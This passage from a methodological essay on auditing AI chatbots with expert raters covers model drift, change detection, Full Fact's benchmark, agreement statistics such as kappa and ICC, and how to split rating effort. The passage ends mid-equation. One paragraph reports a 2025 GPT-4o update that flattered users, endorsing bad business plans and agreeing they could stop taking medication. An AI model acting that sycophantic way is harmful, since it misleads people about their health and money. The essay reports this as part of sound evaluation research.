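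The later version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers and still shows a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. The March model may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the rest.

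The coding results support the objection more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March version, so its code had improved even though its score fell. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

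In an expert audit, specialists mark what a product returns to a particular prompt. If that behaviour changes, the published score is out of date, even if a different prompt would recover the earlier answer. The auditors still shouldn't write that the model has lost its medical knowledge, because its behaviour can change without such a loss.

### Changes that nobody announced

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. Auditors have a harder problem when a provider changes a product without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues repeated part of an August 2025 test in early October, using the same API name for ChatGPT-5. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly the reverse in October. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, and one dated version of GPT-5 graded both models, so a grading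 fault is unlikely to explain the change. Each model had only 14 conversations on each date, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance.

Providers have acknowledged some changes of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and within 48 hours users were posting screenshots of the model endorsing disastrous business plans and agreeing that it was reasonable to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update days later. According to tianpan.co's *Model Fingerprinting* (2026), developers had received no notice and had no automatic way to detect the change. An audit that collected half its answers before the update and half after would have averaged results from two different versions of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes three incidents involving Grok in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

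Less visible changes can come from the way a provider runs a model. Leshin and colleagues list numerical compression, caching, routing and hardware among the things that can change an API's answers while it appears to work normally. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add that providers have a motive to compress models, because compressed models are cheaper to run and customers usually can't inspect what they are getting.

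Researchers have developed several ways to detect such changes from outside. Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor periodically sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the distribution of answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each word, which can reveal a change with far fewer queries than comparing the words. According to the paper, third parties left most APIs unmonitored because existing methods cost too much.

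*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects model changes using only the text of the answers. In 23 days, the method found eight model replacements across 93 commercial API endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). At that rate, an audit of four endpoints would have about a 10% chance of at least one change during a week of collection and about a 74% chance over three months. Chat products may change more or less often than these endpoints, but the calculation is a good reason to collect answers quickly.

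None of these detectors can replace a second review by an expert. They may flag a tiny numerical change that no specialist would notice, and a monitor on the API can miss new instructions or a new search index in the chat product.

### Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions

After its trial, Full Fact built the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, which it uses to ask leading chatbots the same questions every day. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers ten weeks. The test included five models, according to the trade publication Disrupts in *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). Full Fact's team annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, and the team published them with its own benchmark answers in an appendix.

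The charity scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether an answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and when a user words the question differently
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole UK where the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

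Consistency is difficult to score on its own because a chatbot may repeat the same wrong answer for ten weeks, or correctly change its answer on the day a benefit rate changes. Raters therefore need a dated answer key to distinguish correct updates from unexplained changes.

Asking the same questions every day can show why a product's answers vary. If a chatbot has an even chance of getting a question right each day, its answer will switch between right and wrong about 35 times in ten weeks. A new version is more likely to cause one lasting switch, often on several questions at once. If answers change on only one topic, a new web page is the more likely cause. When an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, auditors need to see the following days' answers to tell these causes apart. Asking the questions twice on some days would also show how much the answers vary within a day.

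In Full Fact's earlier trial, reporters asked each question shortly before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. Every model that had misidentified a fake picture from a Ryanair flight identified it correctly after publication. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok no longer attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer included the false claim that he was not the mayor. With only one answer before publication and one after, a change could be due to chance. However, several corrected answers cited Full Fact's article, which is better evidence that the article caused the correction.

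Ten weeks of answers still cover only 22 questions. With the variances from assistant B's example, the standard error of a score would be about seven points even with unlimited daily runs. The design works well for finding unstable answers but much less well for ranking chatbots on civic questions in general.

### A collection protocol

The invented audit can guard against most of these problems at modest cost. Before collecting anything, the team decides which version of each product it is testing and records:

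- the product, subscription tier, interface and any model name on display
- the settings for search, reasoning, memory, language and location
- the exact prompt, and the date and time with the time zone
- the complete answer, with saved copies of the pages it cites
- every refusal, error message and retry

The team asks each question in a new conversation with memory switched off, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. It also decides in advance when to retry a question. If it retries when one assistant returns an error but not when another does, it gives one of them an extra chance.

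The team shuffles the questions and then puts each one to all four assistants within a few minutes, in random order. If it finished A on Monday and started D on Friday, any difference in server load, news or product version would look like a difference between A and D. Random order stops these influences from consistently favouring one assistant, though it doesn't remove them. One or two days should be enough to collect the 160 answers.

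Audits often take months to mark and publish, and products can change in the meantime, as happened with a Stanford study of legal research tools and a broadcasters' audit of news assistants. The team can check for this by choosing a random subset of questions before seeing any marks and asking them again just before publication. If the team repeated only the questions B had passed, B would fail about three of the 30 the second time even if the product hadn't changed, because six of those passes would have come from questions that B passes only half the time.

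The same specialist marks the old and new answers together, in random order and without dates. Otherwise a rater who has become stricter could make an unchanged product look worse. If the audit uses a model as a rater, the team also has to check that model for drift.

Repeating a small subset of the questions detects only large changes. If 15% of marks differ between runs of an unchanged product, four or more of ten marks would change about 5% of the time. If a new version doubled that rate to 30%, four or more would change only about 35% of the time. Repeating all 40 questions and looking for 11 or more changed marks would detect the same doubling about 69% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

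Auditors can spot some signs of drift without a specialist. The average length of GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions fell from 638 characters to four between March and June 2023. A quick comparison of length, format, refusals and cited sources would have revealed this change before anyone marked an answer.

If answers to the subset change, the team first repeats it the next day to rule out a temporary fault. If the change persists and affects only one assistant, it is safest to collect and mark answers to all 40 questions again for all four assistants. Replacing only the changed assistant's answers would give it later sources than its competitors had. If all four assistants have changed on the same questions, the facts may have changed, so the team checks the answer key first.

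A team that can't collect answers a second time can still publish the original scores as results for the products as they were on the test dates. It should report the shift beside the affected score and withdraw any claim about that assistant's current place in the ranking. Averaging scores from the old and new answers would give a result that describes neither version of the product.

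## How far experts disagree and how to measure it

One specialist marked all 160 answers in the invented audit, so the scores depend on that person's standards as well as on the assistants. To find out how much the choice of specialist matters, the team can ask a second specialist to mark the same answers without seeing the first marks.

### Why specialists disagree

Some disagreement comes from vague criteria. If the instructions say only that an answer must be "acceptable", one pharmacist may pass any answer that names the drug interaction, while another also expects advice on what to do about it. Missing context can also cause disagreement. When a question asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure tablet, one rater may picture a healthy patient and another a patient with kidney disease. Some answers are borderline, such as one that gives the right warning in its last sentence.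 The same rater might pass that answer one day and fail it another.

Raters also differ in severity, a steady tendency to score lower or higher than others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored the same model conversations. One rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21 and agreed much more closely with each other than with him.

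Experts can also disagree about what makes a good answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three psychiatrists 360 answers by four models to mental health questions. The psychiatrists practised using the rubric (the written marking instructions) for 90 minutes, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They agreed least on whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this criterion because they didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the more lenient one scored 4.

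Each psychiatrist consistently applied a clear but different rule, so an average score of 3 represents neither rule. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about GPT-5 than about the other three models on this criterion, so replacing one psychiatrist could change GPT-5's score more than the others'. Auditors can choose one rule in advance and publish it, or report a separate score under each rule.

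### Coefficients of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two raters mark the same way. It is easy to understand but includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall pass rate but marked at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A weighted version for ordered scales treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

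Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between marks for the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between marks picked at random from the whole set. Auditors can define disagreement to suit the scale, for example as the squared difference between two numerical scores. Alpha also works when some raters skip some answers.

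For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from differences between the answers. One common version is

ICC = *σ*²(answers) / (*σ*²(answers) + *σ*²(raters) + *σ*²(residual))

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) gives four questions for choosing among the several other versions. Do the same raters score everything? Do they represent a wider pool of raters? Will the study use one rater's score or an average? Does it need raters to give the same scores, or only to put the answers in the same order? Publishing a score of 82.5% requires raters to give the same scores, while ranking systems that every rater has marked mainly requires them to put the answers in the same order.

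The version of the ICC used can change how agreement is rated. In the psychiatrists' study, the ICC for all criteria together was 0.27 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual guidelines, and 0.53 for the average of three raters, which is fair.

For pass/fail marks, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 50% instead of estimating it, so PABAK = 2*p*ₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 does estimate chance agreement, but its estimate depends less on how common passes are.

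| Coefficient | Marks it suits | Raters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Pass/fail or other categories | Two | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, or ordered scales if weighted | Two | Falls when nearly all answers get the same mark |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Has the same problem, and mixes severity with random disagreement |
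| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more, though Geijer and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of three | Has many versions, which give different values |
| PABAK | Pass/fail | Two | Only rescales percent agreement |

Alpha can mislead because it mixes severity with random disagreement, and a steady difference in severity is enough to make it negative. Alpha was −0.20 for the psychiatrists' scores on the limits of AI, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But the strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer the same score, so the psychiatrists had little chance to rank the answers in opposite orders.

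### The prevalence problem

Suppose two experts mark 40 answers and disagree on six, with each expert passing three that the other fails. The table shows the coefficients for a set of mostly good answers and for an evenly mixed set.

| | Mostly good answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts pass | 32 | 17 |
| Both experts fail | 2 | 17 |
| Experts split | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
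| Expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the first set each expert passes 35 answers and fails five. Chance agreement is therefore (35/40)² + (5/40)², or 78%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.31. In the second set each expert passes half the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70.

In an extreme case from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 edited texts to see whether the intended feature had changed. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98% of the texts, but kappa was zero. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every item the same mark and the other does not, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement.

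Statisticians often call this a paradox, and some advise auditors to replace kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends Gwet's AC1 once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. That threshold seems too low. For two experts who have equal pass rates and agree on 85% of answers, kappa falls only from 0.69 to 0.60 as the pass rate rises from 60% to 75%.

The low kappa in the first set is also informative, because each expert failed five answers but only two of the failures were the same. If an audit compares good products by counting their failures, its results will depend heavily on which expert does the marking. PABAK and AC1 hide this problem. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend supplementing kappa instead of replacing it, and describe separate measures of agreement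 on positive and negative marks. In the first set, agreement is 91% on passes and 40% on failures. Publishing the four counts behind the coefficients lets readers calculate any of these measures.

Small audits also measure agreement imprecisely. The usual 95% interval around the kappa of 0.31 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 responses, and on the criterion they found hardest, kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Labels such as "moderate" for values between 0.41 and 0.60 suggest more precision than these samples provide. For comparison, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used 480 responses to test whether average kappa was closer to 0.80 than to 0.60.

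### Where physicians' disagreement comes from in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of AI answers in health conversations. Part of it records whether physicians thought an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Nearly all cases were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

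The analysis divided the variance in the marks into three components:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 81.8% |

Severity therefore contributed little to disagreement among the physicians. Removing the votes of the seven with the most unusual marking patterns reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Severity mattered much more among the three psychiatrists, probably because a five-point scale leaves more room for it than a yes-or-no judgement on a specific criterion. A panel of three may also include an unusually strict member by chance, and an audit with two or three raters has the same risk.

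Borgohain and Mariathas describe the 81.8% as a mixture of pattern noise, which is a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise, which is the variation in one physician's judgement from day to day. They couldn't separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice. Occasion noise could be large, since in a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline biopsies repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time. But much of the pattern noise may be considered professional opinion, like the stricter psychiatrist's rule about reminders, so it would be wrong to read the 81.8% as random error.

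The residual also contains real differences between answers, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. When both physicians pass a good answer and both fail a bad one on the same criterion, the difference between the answers goes into the residual even though the physicians agreed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this part. If two physicians split on 22% of cases, their disagreement contributes a variance of about 0.11 (half the split rate), which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. That leaves roughly 20 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points, which must reflect differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

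Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. Cases in the lowest quality group, where fewer than half the marks were passes, had a disagreement rate of 38.5%, compared with 1.9% where nearly all the marks were passes. Part of this difference is built in, because Borgohain and Mariathas calculated quality and disagreement from the same marks, and an answer that half the physicians pass is disputed by definition. When they left each case out of its own quality estimate, the pattern remained, but quality explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

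Physicians also disagreed more when information was missing or ambiguous. They disagreed on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases involving a question that medicine hasn't settled. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations with these categories. Auditors can therefore reduce disagreement by adding details such as age, other medicines and kidney function to their questions, but most of it would remain, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation. Real patients also often leave such details out, and an audit that always supplies them doesn't test whether an assistant asks for them.

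### Ten German physicians without calibration

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) reports unusually complete data on agreement. Ten physicians marked five models' short answers to the same 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. They could see a reference answer and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. They worked independently, with no calibration or discussion.

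For each model, the study averaged kappa over all 45 pairs of physicians. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and percent agreement from 80% to 89%. The same physicians agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21.

The prevalence problem also appears here. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66). Someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that the small model's answers were harder to mark.

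The German physicians agreed much better without training than the psychiatrists did after 90 minutes of calibration training. But the models the physicians rated only had to fill a gap in a sentence with a medical term, while the psychiatrists judged qualities such as empathy in full replies. The comparison suggests that auditors shouldn't expect training to overcome a vague or contested criterion, though it doesn't show that training is useless.

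### Blinding, calibration and rubrics

Blinding means hiding which product wrote each answer, so that a rater's opinion of a company can't affect the mark. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated anonymised responses. Removing the product's name may not be enough, because a familiar layout or phrase can identify an assistant. The team in the invented audit can remove logos, put all the answers in the same typeface and shuffle their order. It should keep anything a user would rely on, such as links to sources. Afterwards it can ask the rater to guess which assistant wrote each answer. With four assistants, a success rate well above 25% means the blinding partly failed.

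Before the audit begins, raters calibrate by marking practice answers and discussing their differences. The clinicians in *ADAPTS* (2026), who scored interviews on the Hamilton scale for depression, had to reach an ICC of 0.8 in training. They then had weekly checks, because a rater's standards can shift through habit or fatigue. Practice answers should come from outside the audit, because raters who have discussed an answer can no longer mark it independently. Calibration also makes raters less typical of their profession, so high agreement among them shows that they can follow the team's rule, but other specialists might not accept that rule.

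A rubric also has to specify how much text each mark covers. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to mark 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Marking six sentences took nearly twice as long as marking the whole answer, but marking three gave similar results and took about as long as marking the whole answer.

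The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The study used Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, assumes a fixed level of chance agreement. Sentence-level marking gave average correctness scores between 0.93 and 0.99, so the physicians had very few errors to disagree about. Two physicians could therefore agree more than nine times out of ten without finding the same errors.

### Adjudication can hide disagreement

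When two raters disagree, auditors often let them discuss the answer until they settle on one mark, or ask a third expert to decide. Either form of adjudication gives every answer a final mark and can correct slips, such as a rater overlooking a sentence. But Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may have more influence on a joint decision. A third expert's vote also creates a majority without resolving the dispute, because a different third expert might have voted the other way.

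The full German study contained 3,800 questions. For 3,600 of them, which had 18,000 answers in total, only two physicians marked the answers at first. These two produced no majority on 2,770 answers (15%), so the tenth physician added a vote. In the end, only 2% of all answers in the study lacked a consensus mark. The final marks alone don't show how often the first two physicians failed to agree.

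Auditors should therefore calculate agreement from the original independent marks, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) did before its two annotators resolved their disagreements. Auditors should also report how many of each product's marks changed in adjudication. If three of A's 33 passes came from a third expert's casting votes, A's lead over B depends entirely on those votes.

### Agreement, validity and large differences

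Raters who agree can all be wrong in the same way, and so can repeated audits. Kowalska and colleagues give the example of two examiners who both misread a grading guideline.

The raters in Bologna and colleagues' study may have shared a bias. When physicians marked whole answers, they scored other physicians' answers at 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they marked individual sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, level with or above both models. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for correctness. Raters may also have had a good reason to mark the short answers down, because an answer can omit something important without containing a false sentence. We can't tell from the agreement figures which explanation is right. To find out, the team would need to compare the marks with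 evidence from outside the panel, such as current guidelines.

Imperfect agreement doesn't necessarily make a ranking unreliable. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two human raters gave the same score 74% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.68. Both still put three AI counsellors in the same order, as did an AI judge. The German models' accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 66.0%, and physicians who agree on more than 80% of answers are very unlikely to reverse the order of the best and worst models. They could more easily reverse the order of the bottom two, which were only 1.4 points apart.

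To see how the size of the lead matters in the invented audit, suppose every answer has a correct mark and each specialist gets some marks wrong at random. Two specialists who are each wrong 8% of the time will agree on about 85% of answers, and two who are each wrong 18% of the time will agree on about 70%, with a kappa of roughly 0.35. The table shows how often one such specialist would give the weaker assistant at least as many passes as the better one.

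| True lead out of 40 answers | 85% agreement | 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answers (A over B) | 21% | 34% |
| 8 answers (A over D) | Under 1% | 9% |
| 20 answers | Almost never | Almost never |

These figures hold only if errors are random and equally common for every assistant. Suppose the second specialist dislikes A's long answers and fails four that the first specialist passed, but gives B the same marks as the first did. The two specialists still agree on 95% of the 80 answers, yet A drops from 33 passes to 29 and finishes behind B.

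## Dividing effort between questions, human raters and automated raters

Suppose the team in the invented audit replaces its pass/fail marks with scores from 1 to 5 and can pay for 120 ratings of each assistant. Three specialists could each rate the answers to the same 40 questions, or the team could write 120 questions and have one specialist rate each answer. Both plans use 120 ratings, but their scores aren't equally precise.

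Generalizability theory is a statistical method for choosing between such plans. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as questions or raters, then predicts the error of untried designs. Language testers have used it for decades, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adapts it to ratings by language models.

### The error in one system's score

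Difficult questions and strict raters don't affect the comparison if every rater who scores a question scores all four assistants' answers to it. The remaining error in one system's score has the variance

error variance = *σ*²(item × system) / *n*(items) + *σ*²(rater × system) / *n*(raters) + *σ*²(residual) / *n*(ratings)

and the standard error is its square root.

The item-by-system component measures how much a system's results vary between questions beyond what difficulty explains. For example, an assistant may know a lot about heart drugs but little about antibiotics. If the team asks each question only once, this component also includes random variation between the system's runs. The rater-by-system component measures raters' steady preferences for or against particular systems, such as a specialist's dislike of A's long answers. The residual is variation specific to one rating, including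 the rater's reaction to that answer and day-to-day inconsistency.

Suppose an earlier audit gave values of 0.20, 0.01 and 0.30 for these components. With 120 ratings per system, the contributions to the error variance are:

| Plan | Items | Raters | Residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, same three raters | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.104 |
| 120 questions, one rater | 0.0017 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.119 |
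| 120 questions, split among twelve raters | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.071 |

The residual contributes the same amount in every plan because each has 120 ratings. Tripling the number of questions cuts the item contribution to a third, but if one specialist rates all 120, the rater contribution triples, which outweighs the gain. A rater variance of 0.01 means a typical preference of only a tenth of a point, but that preference affects every score the rater gives, so with a single rater the standard error would stay above 0.10 even with thousands of questions. Splitting the questions among twelve raters keeps the benefit of the extra questions and averages out the raters' preferences.

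The standard error of the difference between two systems is √2 times that of a single system's score. Detecting a difference with 80% power would require a true gap of roughly 0.28 points with twelve raters, 0.41 with three raters and 40 questions, and 0.47 with one rater.

Twelve specialists may also be easier to recruit than expected, because each would spend under seven hours rating four answers to each of ten questions, at ten minutes an answer. Each member of a panel of three would need about 27 hours. However, a 90-minute training session would take 18 hours of expert time for twelve people, compared with 4.5 hours for three, in addition to the 80 hours of rating that either panel would do.

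These figures leave out the cost of the questions. Writing a good case and checking its reference answer can take an expert much longer than rating one response. For a fixed number of raters, the most efficient number of ratings per answer is

√( (cost of a question / cost of one round of ratings) × *σ*²(residual) / *σ*²(item × system) )

where one round means rating all the systems' answers to a question once. If a question costs as much as one round, the result is 1.2, so one rating per answer is about right. If it costs four times as much, the result is 2.4, and the team should collect two.

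### Evidence for one rating per answer

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google tested this trade-off with expert translators in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They had three professionals rate every translation of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured stability as the probability that a second study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

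For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. For English–German, rankings were about twice as stable when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations to raters without restriction. Unrestricted assignment can give most of one system's outputs to a lenient rater, which raises that system's score.

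The evidence on spreading work among raters is mixed. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese, rankings were more stable when a few raters rated most of the documents. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese raters largely agreeing on the overall ranking but disagreeing about individual documents. The simulation may also have favoured concentrated workloads. If each of the two batches of Chinese documents went to one of three raters, one in nine pairs of simulated studies would contain exactly the same ratings, and so the same ranking. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence for relying on one or two specialists.

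In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related result for comparing the accuracy of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two groups). With a fixed budget of noisy labels, it's best to label more items once each instead of taking a majority vote on fewer. Pass/fail marks resemble this case, but extra items don't remove a rater's consistent preference for one product.

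### Why some answers still need two ratings

If every answer gets one rating, the team can't calculate agreement between raters. A score of 2 could mean a poor answer or a rater who misread it. The team also can't separate the item-by-system component from the residual and can estimate only their sum, which is 0.50 in the example. The sum is enough to calculate a standard error, but the team needs the separate values to plan the next audit. If the item-by-system component were 0.05 and the residual 0.45, a second rating of the same answers would be almost as useful as a rating of new ones.

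Having two of the twelve specialists rate each question in a random subset reduces precision only slightly. If there are 100 questions and 20 are rated twice, the total is still 120 ratings per system, and the standard error rises from 0.071 to about 0.074. The subset has to be random because specialists who double-rate only the difficult answers will seem to agree less than they do across all answers.

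A small panel can't estimate its own rater component precisely. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data with three language models as raters, the estimated variance in rater severity is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A panel of three doctors would give a similarly imprecise estimate. The team can instead take a value from a larger study or calculate the standard error for several plausible values. A larger panel also reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the rater-by-system component were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the standard error would rise from 0.104 to 0.155 with three raters and 40 questions, but only from 0.071 to 0.091 with twelve raters and 120 questions.

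A standard error calculated from the spread across questions leaves this risk out. With 120 questions and one rater, it would be 0.065 instead of the true 0.119.

The lower figure is correct if the team wants to know only what that specialist thinks, as a hospital may if its chief pharmacist approves all software. Generalizability theory calls such a rater "fixed", and the rater term drops out of the formula. Raters are "random" if they represent a wider profession, which is how most readers will interpret a published ranking by doctors or lawyers.

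### Why some studies call for dozens of raters per item

Several well-known studies recommend more ratings per item, which seems to contradict the advice so far. In an early one, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues reviewed 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the experiments, researchers tested 100 items or fewer, and in 57% they collected three ratings per item.

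Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments, using estimates of how much items and raters vary in several large datasets. With the higher estimates of variation, which were more typical, three raters and 100 items had too little power to detect a true difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the lower estimates, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. They concluded that researchers should use more raters per item.

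That advice doesn't address how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Going from three raters to ten on the same 100 items more than triples the number of ratings and always increases power. If every rater rates every item, it also adds people to the panel, which reduces the rater-by-system error. The simulation doesn't show that ten ratings on each of 100 items are better than one rating on each of 1,000 items by the same ten people.

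*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024, later revised for a 2026 conference) held the total number of ratings fixed and suggests that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile. The researchers fitted simulations to datasets in which people had rated how toxic or offensive online comments were. They simulated two models, one whose ratings had the same distribution as people's and one whose distribution was slightly different. Their main metric was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the average human rating of the same comment.

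This metric needs many ratings per comment because noise in the human average increases the measured error of both models and hides part of the gap between them. Suppose individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A always predicts the true average, and model B is always 0.1 too high. With one human rating per comment, A's expected error is 0.239 and B's is 0.253, so the measured gap is about 0.013 instead of the true 0.1. With 100 ratings per comment, the measured gap is 0.076. If there are 1,000 ratings in total, the expected gap is about seven standard errors with 100 ratings on each of ten comments, and about four with one rating on each of 1,000 comments. Ten comments are enough here only because B is too high by the same amount on every comment.

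The best split between items and ratings depends on the metric. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. A small error in that average often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings per item add little.

They also assumed that ratings of different items were independent, although one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they tracked raters across conversations. In a second dataset, groups of people each rated a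 batch of 20 comments for toxicity. Allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In both datasets, the simpler calculation overstated how much independent evidence the ratings contained.

The best number of ratings per item again depended on the metric, and it also depended on the dataset. In the toxicity data, after Pandita and colleagues allowed for batches, one rating per comment gave the lowest p-value for accuracy, and 20 gave the lowest for mean absolute error. In the chatbot conversations, even accuracy was best measured with 40 ratings per item.

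Most of these studies treat people's ratings as the correct answers and test how well a model predicts them. In an expert audit, specialists rate the assistants' answers directly, and the published result is usually an average over questions. Errors in individual ratings cancel out in an average, so adding questions and raters overall helps more than collecting more ratings per answer. An audit that reports what share of doctors would accept each answer does need many ratings per answer, because it measures each answer separately.

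### Adjusting for severe and lenient raters

Differences in severity between raters no longer cancel out if a rater drops out halfway, or if the audit compares answers in several languages and no rater reads them all. In those cases, the team can estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it.

A common method is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to compare people and language models as raters of hate speech. Applied to an expert audit, their equation is

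log( *P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁ ) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

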